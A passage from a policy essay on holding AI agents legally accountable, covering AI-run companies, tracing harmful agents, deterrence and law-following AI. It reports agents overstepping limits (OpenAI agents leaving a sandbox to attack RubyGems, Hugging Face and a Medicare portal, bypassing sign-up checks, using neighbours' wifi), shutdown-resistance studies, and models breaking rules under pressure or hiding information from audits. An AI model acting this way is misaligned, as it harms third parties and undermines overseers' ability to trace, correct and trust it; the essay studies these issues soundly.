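Arbel and colleagues consider a broader objection, often called gradual disempowerment: successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy, with humans losing influence along the way. They reply that AI will become a larger part of the economy with or without A-corps, and that without them the profits may go to the few companies that own the technology. The taxes they propose on A-corps could support people who had lost their jobs, or fund a basic income for everyone. Taxes on human workers can lead them to work less,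 but an AI system may have no interest in leisure, so taxing A-corps might do less economic damage.

Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, allow an A-corp to grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy conduct, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems didn't all have the same goals. The limit on growth seems the most useful, because officials could apply it before an A-corp became powerful. But all three depend on legislators remaining willing to act against the interests of rich A-corps, and political spending could make legislators less willing. A statute could prohibit political spending by A-corps from the start, though American courts might strike down that provision.

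Human ownership would slow the process. As long as owners can withdraw the profits, a successful A-corp mostly makes its owner rich, which may increase inequality but doesn't put AI systems in charge. The danger would grow if owners had to leave most of the money under AI control to keep up with competitors.

### Which proposals the objections apply to

Opponents often fail to distinguish three objections: that an AI system shouldn't be a legal person, that no human would be responsible for it, and that it shouldn't own assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies can separate. A legislature could, for instance, let people sue an entity without letting it own land or fund an election campaign.

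None of the three objections applies to an identifier that leads to a verified person, because it serves only to find a responsible human and gives the agent no rights or property. Hadfield and colleagues accordingly discuss identifiers and registration separately from the possibility that AI systems might one day sue and be sued. But an identifier issued without checking who is behind the agent may still leave nobody responsible.

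In a human-owned company such as the A-corp, the company would be the legal person and the AI systems would only run it. Nay can therefore promote Delaware's AIC while arguing, with Gervais, that AI systems don't need to be legal persons. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems any legal personhood. A law that did only that wouldn't stop an AI system from running a company. To prevent that, legislators would need something closer to LoPucki's ban on algorithmic control.

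A-corps might still make it easier to argue for AI rights. Ehrett thinks people could base a case for AI personhood on the rights companies already have under American law. Some groups, including the Sentience Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights, already want AI personhood (Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). If an AI system already decided how its company used the right to free speech, giving the system that right directly might seem a small step.

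**A responsible human.** This objection applies fully to a company that Bayern's method has left without any humans. It applies less to an A-corp, whose owner is known and remains liable for their own wrongs. But an owner who leaves everything to AI managers is more like a small shareholder than the manager of a temple. A statute could require the owner to appoint someone to supervise the AI managers, but supervision would require some of the labour that the A-corp was meant to save.

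The A-corp proposal is most open to criticism on asset ownership, because it relies on AI systems having something to lose. An A-corp with $500 can't threaten human control of the economy, but a court can't do much to punish it. Letting it own $500 million would give it far more to lose, but would also let it do far more harm. A cap on assets would make A-corps less dangerous but weaken the penalties meant to keep them within the law.

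## Whether harmful acts can be traced in practice

A court can't penalise an A-corp, or the person behind an ordinary agent, until somebody proves whose agent caused the harm. That proof has three parts.

1. Somebody has to connect the act to a system. The victim's records may show that a file was copied at 3 a.m., but investigators usually need matching records from whoever was running the agent. They won't get far if the agent worked through another company's computers or nobody kept the records.
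2. Somebody has to connect the system to a registered identity, such as an A-corp's number. The best evidence is a signed credential, followed by the records of the account that ran the agent. An agent may have shown no credential, shown a stolen one, or never had one.
3. Somebody has to connect the registered identity to a real human. This takes a register whose entries an official has checked. Even then, the owner on record may be a shell company (one with no real business of its own) or a person paid to lend their name.

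A hit-and-run driver can avoid being traced in much the same ways. The witness may not be able to identify the car, the plate may be false, or the registered keeper may not exist.

### Harm that nobody signs for

IDs, signed permissions and A-corps do little to help trace the agent behind a break-in or an accident, because the victim never had the chance to refuse an unsigned request.

Compulsory registration wouldn't by itself make harmful acts traceable. Arbel and colleagues mention, among other victims, a neighbour whose property is damaged by an AI-operated drone. Their proposal would put the drone's owner on a register but require agents to show credentials only when transacting, so the neighbour wouldn't know which entry to look up.

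Physical machines can display an identifier all the time. Cars carry number plates, and American rules require most registered drones to broadcast an identifier while they fly. Keeping an identifier on software is harder. A developer could attach one to everything an agent sends over the internet, but a user who wanted to stay hidden would remove it.

The rule that an A-corp has acted only if it used its credential makes sense for contracts, since it stops a stranger from committing the company to a purchase by claiming to speak for it. But under the same rule, A-corp #47291 would be liable for a break-in if its manager issued the Qwen agents a signed token to use the defence contractor's network, and not if the manager sent them the same instruction unsigned. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to respond to incentives, and a manager that did so would learn to leave its riskiest instructions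 unsigned.

The contractor could still sue a careless human owner. But if no human could feasibly have prevented the harm from an unsigned break-in, the contractor might have nobody to sue.

Arbel and colleagues may not have meant the rule to apply this broadly, since their examples of acts that need a credential are making contracts, applying for loans and disposing of assets. A statute could limit the rule to transactions like these. But an A-corp should be liable for harm caused by any agent that it started, instructed or paid to run, whether or not the agent signed anything.

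Payment is probably the easiest link between an agent and a person to prove, because most agents run on rented computing power. If an agent breaks into a server, the victim's logs show the time and the internet address it connected from. The hosting company that controls the address should know which customer was using it, and the customer's payments lead to a bank or card company that has checked the customer's identity. If the agent used a commercial model, the model's provider may also have a transcript of its instructions and actions.

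A court could presume that an agent belongs to whoever paid for its computing power, unless that customer shows that someone had hijacked the account. British law handles speeding similarly. After a camera records a speeding car's number plate, the registered keeper has to tell the police who was driving.

Harmful acts can't be traced if the records have been deleted by the time somebody asks for them. Governments could require hosting companies and model providers to check who their customers are, keep account and connection records for a fixed period, and preserve all records about an agent once a victim complains. Keeping every transcript for years would be harder to justify, because transcripts contain people's medical questions and business plans. A sensible compromise would be to keep account records for perhaps two years and customers' transcripts for a much shorter time. Developers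 could keep transcripts of their own tests for longer, since these involve fewer private users.

### Three incidents from 2026

In 2026 investigators traced three incidents to agents that OpenAI was running internally, all without the help of a registered identity.

The earliest involved RubyGems, a site where programmers share packages of Ruby code. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, and RubyGems blocked new sign-ups for four days. Security companies were puzzled about the purpose, because the packages were collecting information that British local councils had already made public. The source was still unidentified when the agents uploaded five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

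The attack was publicly linked to OpenAI on 11 September, four months after the main wave. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) analysed the packages without access to OpenAI's internal records. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". An AI-text detector classed the packages they tested as entirely AI-written. The agents also used the same retrieval methods as a group of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. The two groups accessed 49 of the same files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

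The names are weak evidence, because anyone can put "oai" in a name, and the program's result would fit an agent from any AI company. The overlap with the wiki is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and a hoaxer in May would apparently have had no published account of the agents' methods to copy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, also found the overlap the most convincing part of the case.

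OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said they had used RubyGems to access the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. The statement doesn't confirm the claim by Kitts and colleagues that the agents also tried to steal users' access keys.

The Australian case began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

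OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the delay from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the agent got in.

In this case OpenAI identified its agent from its own records, and the agency seems to have learned of the access only from the email. People at RubyGems told Kitts and colleagues that OpenAI had never informed them it was responsible for the incident there. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI couldn't find the incident in its logs, or it found it and chose not to tell RubyGems. If OpenAI's review turned up one agent's visit to one Australian portal, it could presumably have turned up thousands of uploads to RubyGems. But an honest oversight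 is still possible, because searching billions of runs is hard without knowing what to look for.

Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, much faster. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it to ask whether it was affected, according to a timeline by Willison. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its systems and began investigating. On 20 July it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face as well.

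Outside investigators had much better evidence here than in the RubyGems case. OpenAI gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Tracing the attack to OpenAI didn't require anyone to decide whether these were one agent or 1,200.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the agents in the attack used credentials that outside parties had left publicly exposed. An investigator who relied on those credentials alone could have blamed the wrong people.

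### Whether a registered identity would have been quicker

The delays had different causes, and a registered identity would have shortened only some of them.

| Delay | Length | Likely effect of a registered identity |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems: from the main wave of uploads to the public link with OpenAI | Four months | Could have cut it to about a day, if the agents had needed an ID to upload |
| Medicare: from the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Little, unless the agency had been checking its logs |
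| Medicare: from that record to the email | At least 29 days | None |
| Medicare: from the email to staff finding it | About 36 hours | None |
| Hugging Face: from the start of the attack to OpenAI's finding | Nine days | Could have saved about a week, if the agents had shown an ID |

RubyGems had the best opportunity to ask for an ID, because the agents had to open accounts and upload packages. But Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed its email confirmation to open many accounts. If RubyGems had required IDs only from agents, these agents might have passed as people.

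The agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have had IDs anyway. The proposals for IDs and A-corps are designed for agents that serve users or act in public, and an agent in a training run or a test may not be meant to do either. These agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment that separates a test from outside systems, so their developer had little reason to give them public IDs.

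A registration law should therefore cover a developer's internal agents if they could reach the internet, even by accident. Registering each of billions of runs separately would be impractical, but a developer could use one registered identity for all its tests and publish the internet addresses that its test systems use. Hugging Face or Services Australia could have checked a suspicious visitor against such a list. Some search engines already publish the addresses of the programs they use to read websites, so that sites can tell the real ones from impostors.

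Published addresses wouldn't help if an agent worked through somebody else's computers. In the RubyGems case, many of the packages used RubyDoc.info, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby code, to fetch the councils' information. A council that checked its logs would probably have found RubyDoc's address and had no reason to suspect OpenAI.

For the Medicare portal, a deadline for notifying victims would have helped more than an ID. OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had got into the portal, but took at least another 29 days to say so. EU law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator after they discover a breach of personal data, and a similar rule for agents would have removed most of that delay. OpenAI published its own framework for reporting incidents six days after the email. Tom's Hardware reports that the framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow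 Track". Any security reasons there may be for delaying publication don't justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

### From a registered name to a real person

Investigators who traced these agents to OpenAI had reached a well-known company. If they traced an agent to an unknown A-corp, they would have to depend on its entry in the register, which would be only as reliable as the check on the person who registered it. The best-known test of such checks is the shell-company experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, which LoPucki cited.

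In the early 2010s the three researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They wrote to firms in more than 180 countries and randomly varied the wording to compare how firms treated an ordinary customer, one whose background suggested corruption, and one whose background suggested terrorist financing. International standards called for the firms to establish who the real owner was, but many did not.

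Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules didn't increase compliance, and offering them extra money reduced it.

A determined founder can also keep asking firms until one requires no documents. If each reply had a 22 per cent chance of requiring none, the overall rate in the experiment, and the replies were independent, someone who received five would have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm. AI agents make this search easier, since one could write to every firm on the list in an afternoon. The experiment may overstate how easy it was to get an anonymous company, though, because a firm that asked for nothing in its first email might have asked for documents before completing the job.

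Since 2016 Britain has published a register of the people who control its companies. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that about 4,000 of them were listed as under two years old. In November 2025 Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and controllers. These should catch such mistakes and inventions, but they can't show that the person named is the real owner.

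Britain also has a separate register for foreign companies that own property there. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, found that information about the real owners was missing or not open to the public for about 70 per cent of the properties, often because a trust was involved.

A state that set up a register of A-corps could avoid many of these problems by activating a company's key only after officials had checked the founder's identity, much as Estonia checks its e-residents. It should repeat the check whenever the company changes hands, because otherwise a founder could pass the check and then sell the company to someone who would fail it.

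Even with identity checks, a company's real owner could still use a nominee, who lends their name to the company for a fee. Investigators could at least question the nominee, who may reveal the real owner to avoid blame. But a victim who can find only the nominee is unlikely to recover much, because nominees tend not to be rich.

### Models that anyone can download

Agents that run on open models are the hardest to trace. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. Someone who does this at home has no account with a model provider, so no outside company has a transcript of what the agent did or can suspend the agent. The Qwen agents in the home-network case ran on an open model.

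Most of the evidence that led to OpenAI would be missing or much weaker if a person were running a criminal agent at home. Kitts and colleagues could treat the agents' habits as a sign of OpenAI's involvement because OpenAI was already known to be running agents with the same habits. If thousands of people had downloaded the same model, those habits might show only which model it was. OpenAI also had extensive logs to search and a reputation to protect, and it confirmed its role in all three incidents. A person running a criminal agent at home would have no such logs or reputation, and would have every reason not to confirm their role.

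Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to verify their identity voluntarily. They concede that some developers wouldn't do so and that users could undo the training. They cite a version of one of OpenAI's open models that volunteers had altered to remove most of its safeguards. Users could also remove an identifier built into the weights, because whoever has the weights can alter them.

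Investigators can still look for traces of the other things an agent needs. The largest open models require far more memory than a home computer has, so many users rent machines from a hosting company. The company has account and payment records even though it doesn't own the model, and the presumption about who paid for the computing power would also work here. It would work less well if the host accepted payment without asking for a name or was in a country that ignored requests for records.

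A smaller model can run on a laptop, in which case the best lead may be the internet connection, since the provider usually knows which subscriber had a given IP address at a given time. The user can hide the address by sending traffic through other people's machines, or use someone else's wifi, as the householder's agents did without being asked to. If the agent stole money, investigators can trace the money to the bank or cryptocurrency exchange where the thief cashes out, but an agent that only damages files leaves no such trail.

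A compulsory register would still help trace harm caused by lawful users of open models. A small firm that used a downloaded model as an agent to pay its invoices would register it, because the bank would otherwise refuse its payments. If the agent later sent threatening demands to the wrong customers, those customers could find out which firm was responsible.

Someone planning a computer break-in would have no reason to register their AI agent. The police would have to look for that person as they look for other computer criminals, and would often fail. Victims would then need compensation that doesn't depend on identifying anyone, such as their own insurance or the shared funds that Gervais and Nay suggest.

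## Whether penalties on an entity change what an AI does

Suppose investigators trace a break-in to an A-corp, and a court orders it to pay the defence contractor. If the company has the money, the contractor gets paid no matter how the AI systems running the company react. But insurance or a solvent owner could also provide compensation. Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to control the company's money because they expect that the risk of losing it will prevent the break-in.

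### How large a penalty has to be

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) summarise it in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, rational people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking it. A court can't collect more than a defendant has, so for a company with limited assets the condition becomes:

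p × min(S, A) > g

Here p is the chance that somebody identifies and penalises the wrongdoer, S is the penalty, A is the value of the assets a court can reach, and g is the gain from the wrong. The term min(S, A) means the smaller of S and A.

Suppose an A-corp could gain $40,000 by using other people's networks without permission, and the penalty is $100,000.

| Chance of a penalty | Assets within reach | Expected penalty | More than the $40,000 gain? |
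|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100,000 or more | $10,000 | No |
| 0.6 | $100,000 or more | $60,000 | Yes |
| 0.6 | $50,000 | $30,000 | No |

Better tracing is enough to deter the richer company. Raising the penalty to $1 million would have no effect on the company with $50,000, because that is all it can lose. To deter it, the chance of a penalty would have to rise above 0.8, or the law would have to require it to hold more than about $67,000. If it held $40,000 or less, even a guaranteed penalty wouldn't deter it.

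A court can also take whatever is left of the gain. If the company started with $50,000 and kept the extra $40,000 in its account, the court could take $90,000. The expected penalty would then be $54,000, which is enough to deter. A dishonest manager would therefore want to spend or move the gain before anybody noticed, and a capital requirement that officials check only at registration wouldn't prevent this.

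An AI agent's gain also doesn't have to be money. In the home-network case, it was a faster connection. A fine deters an agent only if losing the money would hurt its goals more than breaking the rule would help them, and nobody knows how to measure that. Legislators therefore couldn't calculate the right penalty as neatly as in the table, but they could still improve tracing and require more capital, which would help deter any agent that cares about keeping the money.

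### Whose loss matters

The penalty also has to fall on the unit whose goals led to the wrong. If Anna and Betty are twins and a court takes $100,000 from Anna for something Betty did, Betty's expected penalty is zero unless she cares what happens to Anna. If the twins share their goals, the court has to be able to reach both twins' money.

Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that faced a real version of this problem. A DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. That provided for the child, but if the twins had separate interests, one was paying for something he hadn't done and couldn't have prevented.

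A fine on an A-corp avoids part of this problem, because it affects every AI system that needs the company's money, whether the systems share a goal or compete. Shutting down a system or deleting its weights is a less reliable penalty. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can make a model accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares the model's goals. An instance whose only goal was to finish one user's project would gain nothing from an archived copy of its weights.

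*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five things a model could treat as itself: its weights, a single instance, its whole model family, a goal or a preference. The researchers train models to adopt each view and study whether changing what a model states about itself changes how it behaves. If so, a developer could change which penalties affect a model's behavior without a change in the law.

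Palisade's shutdown tests, described earlier, offered some evidence that models try to preserve themselves. One model, o3, resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", though the other models did not. Later work makes self-preservation a less likely explanation for the resistance.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 managed to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that the instruction took priority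 over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told that they could shut down by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them that the developers were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to protect itself or its copies should have resisted more, so the models had probably treated the shutdown script as an obstacle to finishing the maths problems. These results weaken the suggestion by Arbel and colleagues that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They are not entirely reassuring about penalties, though, because an agent determined to finish its task may also treat a fine as an obstacle to get around.

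### What an AI would need in order to respond

Agents already adjust to costs. If a computer is slow, for example, an agent may move its work to the cloud. Arbel and colleagues conclude that legal penalties will influence agents too, provided that the penalties really affect an agent's goals and that the agent learns about them while it is operating. But a slow computer delays the agent immediately, whereas a lawsuit may arrive two years after the agent has finished. For a future lawsuit to affect what it does now, an agent has to meet four conditions:

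- It knows the rule and has some idea of the penalty.
- It expects somebody to detect the wrong and trace it to the company.
- It values the company's assets for something beyond its present task.
- It can act on the calculation, even when a user is pressing it to hurry.

The argument for the third condition is that agents need resources to achieve their goals. Thorstad criticises a similar argument about survival. Even if surviving would help an agent achieve one of its goals, it may have other goals that matter more to it, so it won't necessarily try to survive. Similarly, an agent that could use $500 next month may still risk it to help a user today, if it was trained to give more weight to helping whoever is asking.

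People often fail to meet these conditions too, and the law still deters many of them. A penalty could therefore be worthwhile even if agents responded to it only sometimes.

### Experiments with fines

Okamoto and colleagues tested how agents respond to legal penalties. Twelve models each played Penny, a company's purchasing assistant on Slack, and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation covered purchases of this size and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate. Obeying the regulation by choosing the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more and added five days to the delivery time.

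The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what Penny knew about enforcement. They ran each combination 25 times.

| Fine | Amount | Likelihood of an audit, as described to Penny | Approximate expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 |
| Medium | $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 |
| Large | $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 |

According to Becker's theory, Penny should disobey when the fine is small and obey when it is large. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did roughly this when the regulation was phrased as a command. It complied in every run when the prompt mentioned no fine, in 34 per cent of runs with a small fine, and in every run with a large one. Adding the small fine reduced compliance by Google's Gemma 4 from 100 to 48 per cent. But five of the twelve models still complied every time, even though breaking the rule would have saved their employer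 money.

The small fine reduced compliance more when the prompt described the regulation without telling anyone to follow it. Compliance then fell from 93 to 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as the price of being late.

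A simpler explanation, which fits Becker's theory, is that a model told nothing about a fine may assume that breaking an environmental regulation could be very expensive. Learning that the fine is small and unlikely would reduce the penalty it expects. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, publicising a weak penalty can be worse than not mentioning a penalty at all.

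Other results fit the theory less well. When the regulation said that certification wasn't mandatory but uncertified suppliers "may cost us extra", Gemini chose a certified supplier in only 18 per cent of runs with the large fine, even though the expected fine was the same as when it had complied every time. Deadlines mattered even more. With the small fine and no command to comply, telling Penny that the purchase was urgent reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less.

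News about enforcement had large effects too. When Penny learned that another company had received a fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 per cent. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. If A-corps existed, it might therefore be useful to publish judgments against them where other companies' agents would read them.

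With 25 runs, each percentage could easily be off by about ten points, and the researchers didn't test the most capable models available at the time. More importantly, any fine would have fallen on Penny's employer, and Penny had no assets of its own to protect. The experiment therefore tested only whether an agent takes account of its principal's costs, which matters for thin identification. A better test of the A-corp would give an agent an account that it needed for later tasks and a chance to gain by breaking a rule. Researchers could then compare its behavior when the fine came out of that account and when it came out of another agent's.

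Models respond to incentives more reliably when they are given the payoffs than when they have to calculate them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how honestly to report the factors behind an answer. Honest reporting had the highest expected payoff under one audit policy, and leaving factors out had the highest under another. When the prompt stated the expected payoff of every option, the models almost always picked the highest. When the prompt only described the policy and the models had to work out the payoffs, they chose the honest report much less often, even where it had the highest payoff. An A-corp's manager would usually have to work out the payoffs too, because statutes don't list the expected payoff of each option.

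Arbel and colleagues have built a public simulation, a website where readers can change the legal incentives facing real language models and see how the models respond. They recommend it to sceptics, but they introduce it without naming the models or saying how often each one obeyed. It may persuade people who think models can't respond to incentives at all, but there is reason for caution about its results. A model that adjusts to payoffs on a website may miss a legal risk in the middle of a long task, and it loses nothing if it chooses badly.

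An agent that misjudges a penalty at first might learn from paying it repeatedly. *Business Arena* (2026) had models run businesses in a simulated marketplace that fined them for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650. All of these figures come from a marketplace with fines, so the stronger models might have behaved just as well without fines. The weaker models' records suggest that even a long series of fines doesn't stop violations by an agent that is bad at following procedures.

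*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared behaviour with and without punishment. The agents played a game in which each player decides how many tokens to contribute for the group's benefit. When players can punish each other, humans' contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens, but the agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on whether an agent punished others in the next. The punishment came from other players rather than a court, but the agents apparently didn't learn from it even though they had the opportunity.

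In *Law in Silico* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B played the citizens of various countries, and simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the perceived punishment became more severe. This does not establish that penalties would change an AI's own behaviour, because a model can correctly predict that people fear prison without acting differently when it faces a fine itself.

### Motives, patience and disasters

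Critics of the A-corp object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AI systems may not. Arbel and colleagues reply that goal-directed behaviour is enough. Bacteria, for example, swim towards nutrients and away from toxins whether or not they feel anything. This is a good answer to the claim that incentives require feelings, but fear also saves people a lot of calculation. Most people would never consider breaking into a defence contractor's network, let alone estimate the chance of being caught. An agent without anything like fear has to notice the risk and work out what it means for its goals, and models are still unreliable at this when nobody states the payoffs.

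An AI system might behave well only until it is rich or powerful enough to do serious harm. This worry is especially awkward for a theory of deterrence, because the theory predicts such behaviour. Suppose an agent could gain $200,000 from a fraud and would lose $1 million if penalised. While the chance of being penalised is 60 per cent, the expected penalty is $600,000 and the agent stays honest. If it later gains control of the logs that investigators would need, and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected penalty drops to $50,000, which is less than the gain, even though neither the agent's goals nor the law has changed. A court could therefore infer little from years of good behaviour about what the agent would do once it could avoid being caught.

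Arbel and colleagues also argue that A-corps would have to develop tools for monitoring their own subagents, and that others could use these tools to monitor A-corps. The tools could be valuable, but a company might prefer to keep its best ones secret, so a statute should give regulators access to them. Arbel and colleagues also expect help from other A-corps, but that help would be less dependable if many A-corps ran on the same model, since they might share the goals that had caused the trouble.

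Damages awarded after a disaster can't deter an agent from causing one that would cost far more than its company owns. An A-corp with $10 million that risks causing $10 billion of harm can lose at most a thousandth of that amount. If the disaster also stopped the courts from working, the A-corp might lose nothing. Arbel and colleagues don't treat this as a separate objection, and their remedy of confiscating a dangerous company's assets would help only if a court acted before the disaster.

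Damages for smaller accidents might help, if courts set them high enough. The law professor Gabriel Weil, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, favours using liability, including punitive damages that exceed the victim's loss, to make AI developers take account of the risks they impose on others. A court could use punitive damages to charge for a disaster that could have happened. If a system did $1 million of damage while running a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 billion of harm, an extra $10 million would reflect that risk. The estimate would be very rough, and the award would have little effect on a company that couldn't pay it. Charging a large developer would make more sense, because it has more money and can change the model. Governments would still need to restrict agents' most dangerous activities in advance.

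### Penalising the developer instead

If a court fined the developer of the agent that broke into the contractor's network, the fine could change the AI's behavior without the agent knowing about it or caring about money. The developer would have a reason to find out what went wrong and retrain the model, and the change could affect every later instance. This indirect route replaces the four conditions on the agent with three on the developer, which has to expect to pay, identify the fault, and correct it without creating another one.

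Developers of large commercial models are better placed to meet these conditions than an agent managing a household's wifi. They usually have lawyers, plenty of assets and records of what their models did. Those records are likely to be useful. Okamoto and colleagues found that Penny's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the 6,743 cases in which Penny broke the rule. A developer reviewing those cases could see that the model had known about the rule and recommended breaking it anyway. The other 4 per cent, in which the reasoning didn't mention the regulation, would be harder to catch. Two of the models with the best compliance, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest rates of these unmentioned violations.

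Developers can also use penalties within training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested occasional audits that added a more trusted measure of quality to a model's training. It varied the audit rate but kept the expected fine the same, so one version audited 2 per cent of the time with a fine of 50 points and another audited 20 per cent of the time with a fine of 5 points. Becker's basic theory predicts no difference, but each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the model's win rate in comparisons scored by an automated judge by 3.9 percentage points. Part of this effect came from the training method, in which a few enormous fines can dominate the updates to a model's weights. The result is therefore poor evidence about how often courts should fine companies, but it does suggest that developers should check often rather than rely on rare, severe penalties.

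A model that is more likely to face an audit when it reports a problem can do better by reporting less. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* calculated how reporters would behave if they always chose the most rewarding option. Under an audit rule that depended on their own reports, they hid information in up to 40 per cent of cases. Making a tenth of the auditing independent of the reports raised the rate of honest reporting to 98.4 per cent. A developer that relies on its agents' accounts of their own conduct should therefore also inspect some of their work at random.

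The indirect route is much weaker when the developer has published the model's weights, because retraining the next version doesn't change the copies people already have. It also achieves little when a careful developer doesn't know what caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues would rather penalise the agent in that case. But if the agent understands its own goals no better than the developer does, it might not be able to correct the problem either.

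### Training agents to follow the law

Deterrence gives an agent a reason to obey the law only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, in high-stakes settings such as government. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* (2026) describes such agents as designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. In the home-network case, refusing illegal orders wouldn't have been enough, because the householder only asked for faster internet. The agents would also have had to refuse to use other people's access points to provide it.

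A law-following agent would still have to know the law and apply it under pressure, but it wouldn't need to expect to be caught or own anything. This approach could therefore work for an agent that exists for five minutes and has no money. It would also suit agents that work for governments, where taxpayers may pay the damages and the officials giving the orders may be little affected.

Some models already behave a little like this. When the regulation was a command, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick complied at least 90 per cent of the time at every level of fine. Okamoto and colleagues also told the agents to follow all applicable laws whatever a user requested. When employees pressed Penny to break the rule, this instruction raised average compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Against a claim of urgency, only Qwen returned to full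 compliance. These instructions were given in a prompt. Training might produce stronger habits, but a developer would need to test those habits against deadlines before relying on them.

Following the law is also harder than following a purchasing rule. An agent would have to decide whether using a default password counted as unauthorised access, and many legal duties depend on vague standards such as reasonable care. The workshop's participants discussed the limits of automated legal reasoning and the danger of "perfect enforcement". Police officers and officials overlook many trivial breaches. An agent that refused to help with any breach, however trivial, could make some badly written laws intolerable. These problems are a good reason to begin with serious crimes, where the rules are clearer and people rarely have a good excuse.

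Most laws apply only to people and companies, so it is also unclear what law an AI agent would be following. One solution is to ask what the law would require of a human who did the same thing. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that this could hide important differences between humans and AI systems, and that it would be better to give agents duties of their own. Such duties could also support claims against an agent's principal, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. A legislature could impose these duties without letting agents own property.

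A-corps could use law-following agents as managers, and a court could still take the company's money if those agents broke the law. But the two approaches may interfere with each other. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of fines out of instructions to models such as Gemini and Gemma, because these models can start to treat a fine as a business cost. The prospect of paying can deter an A-corp's managers, however, only if they know roughly what a violation would cost.

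## Whether a separate entity shields the people behind it

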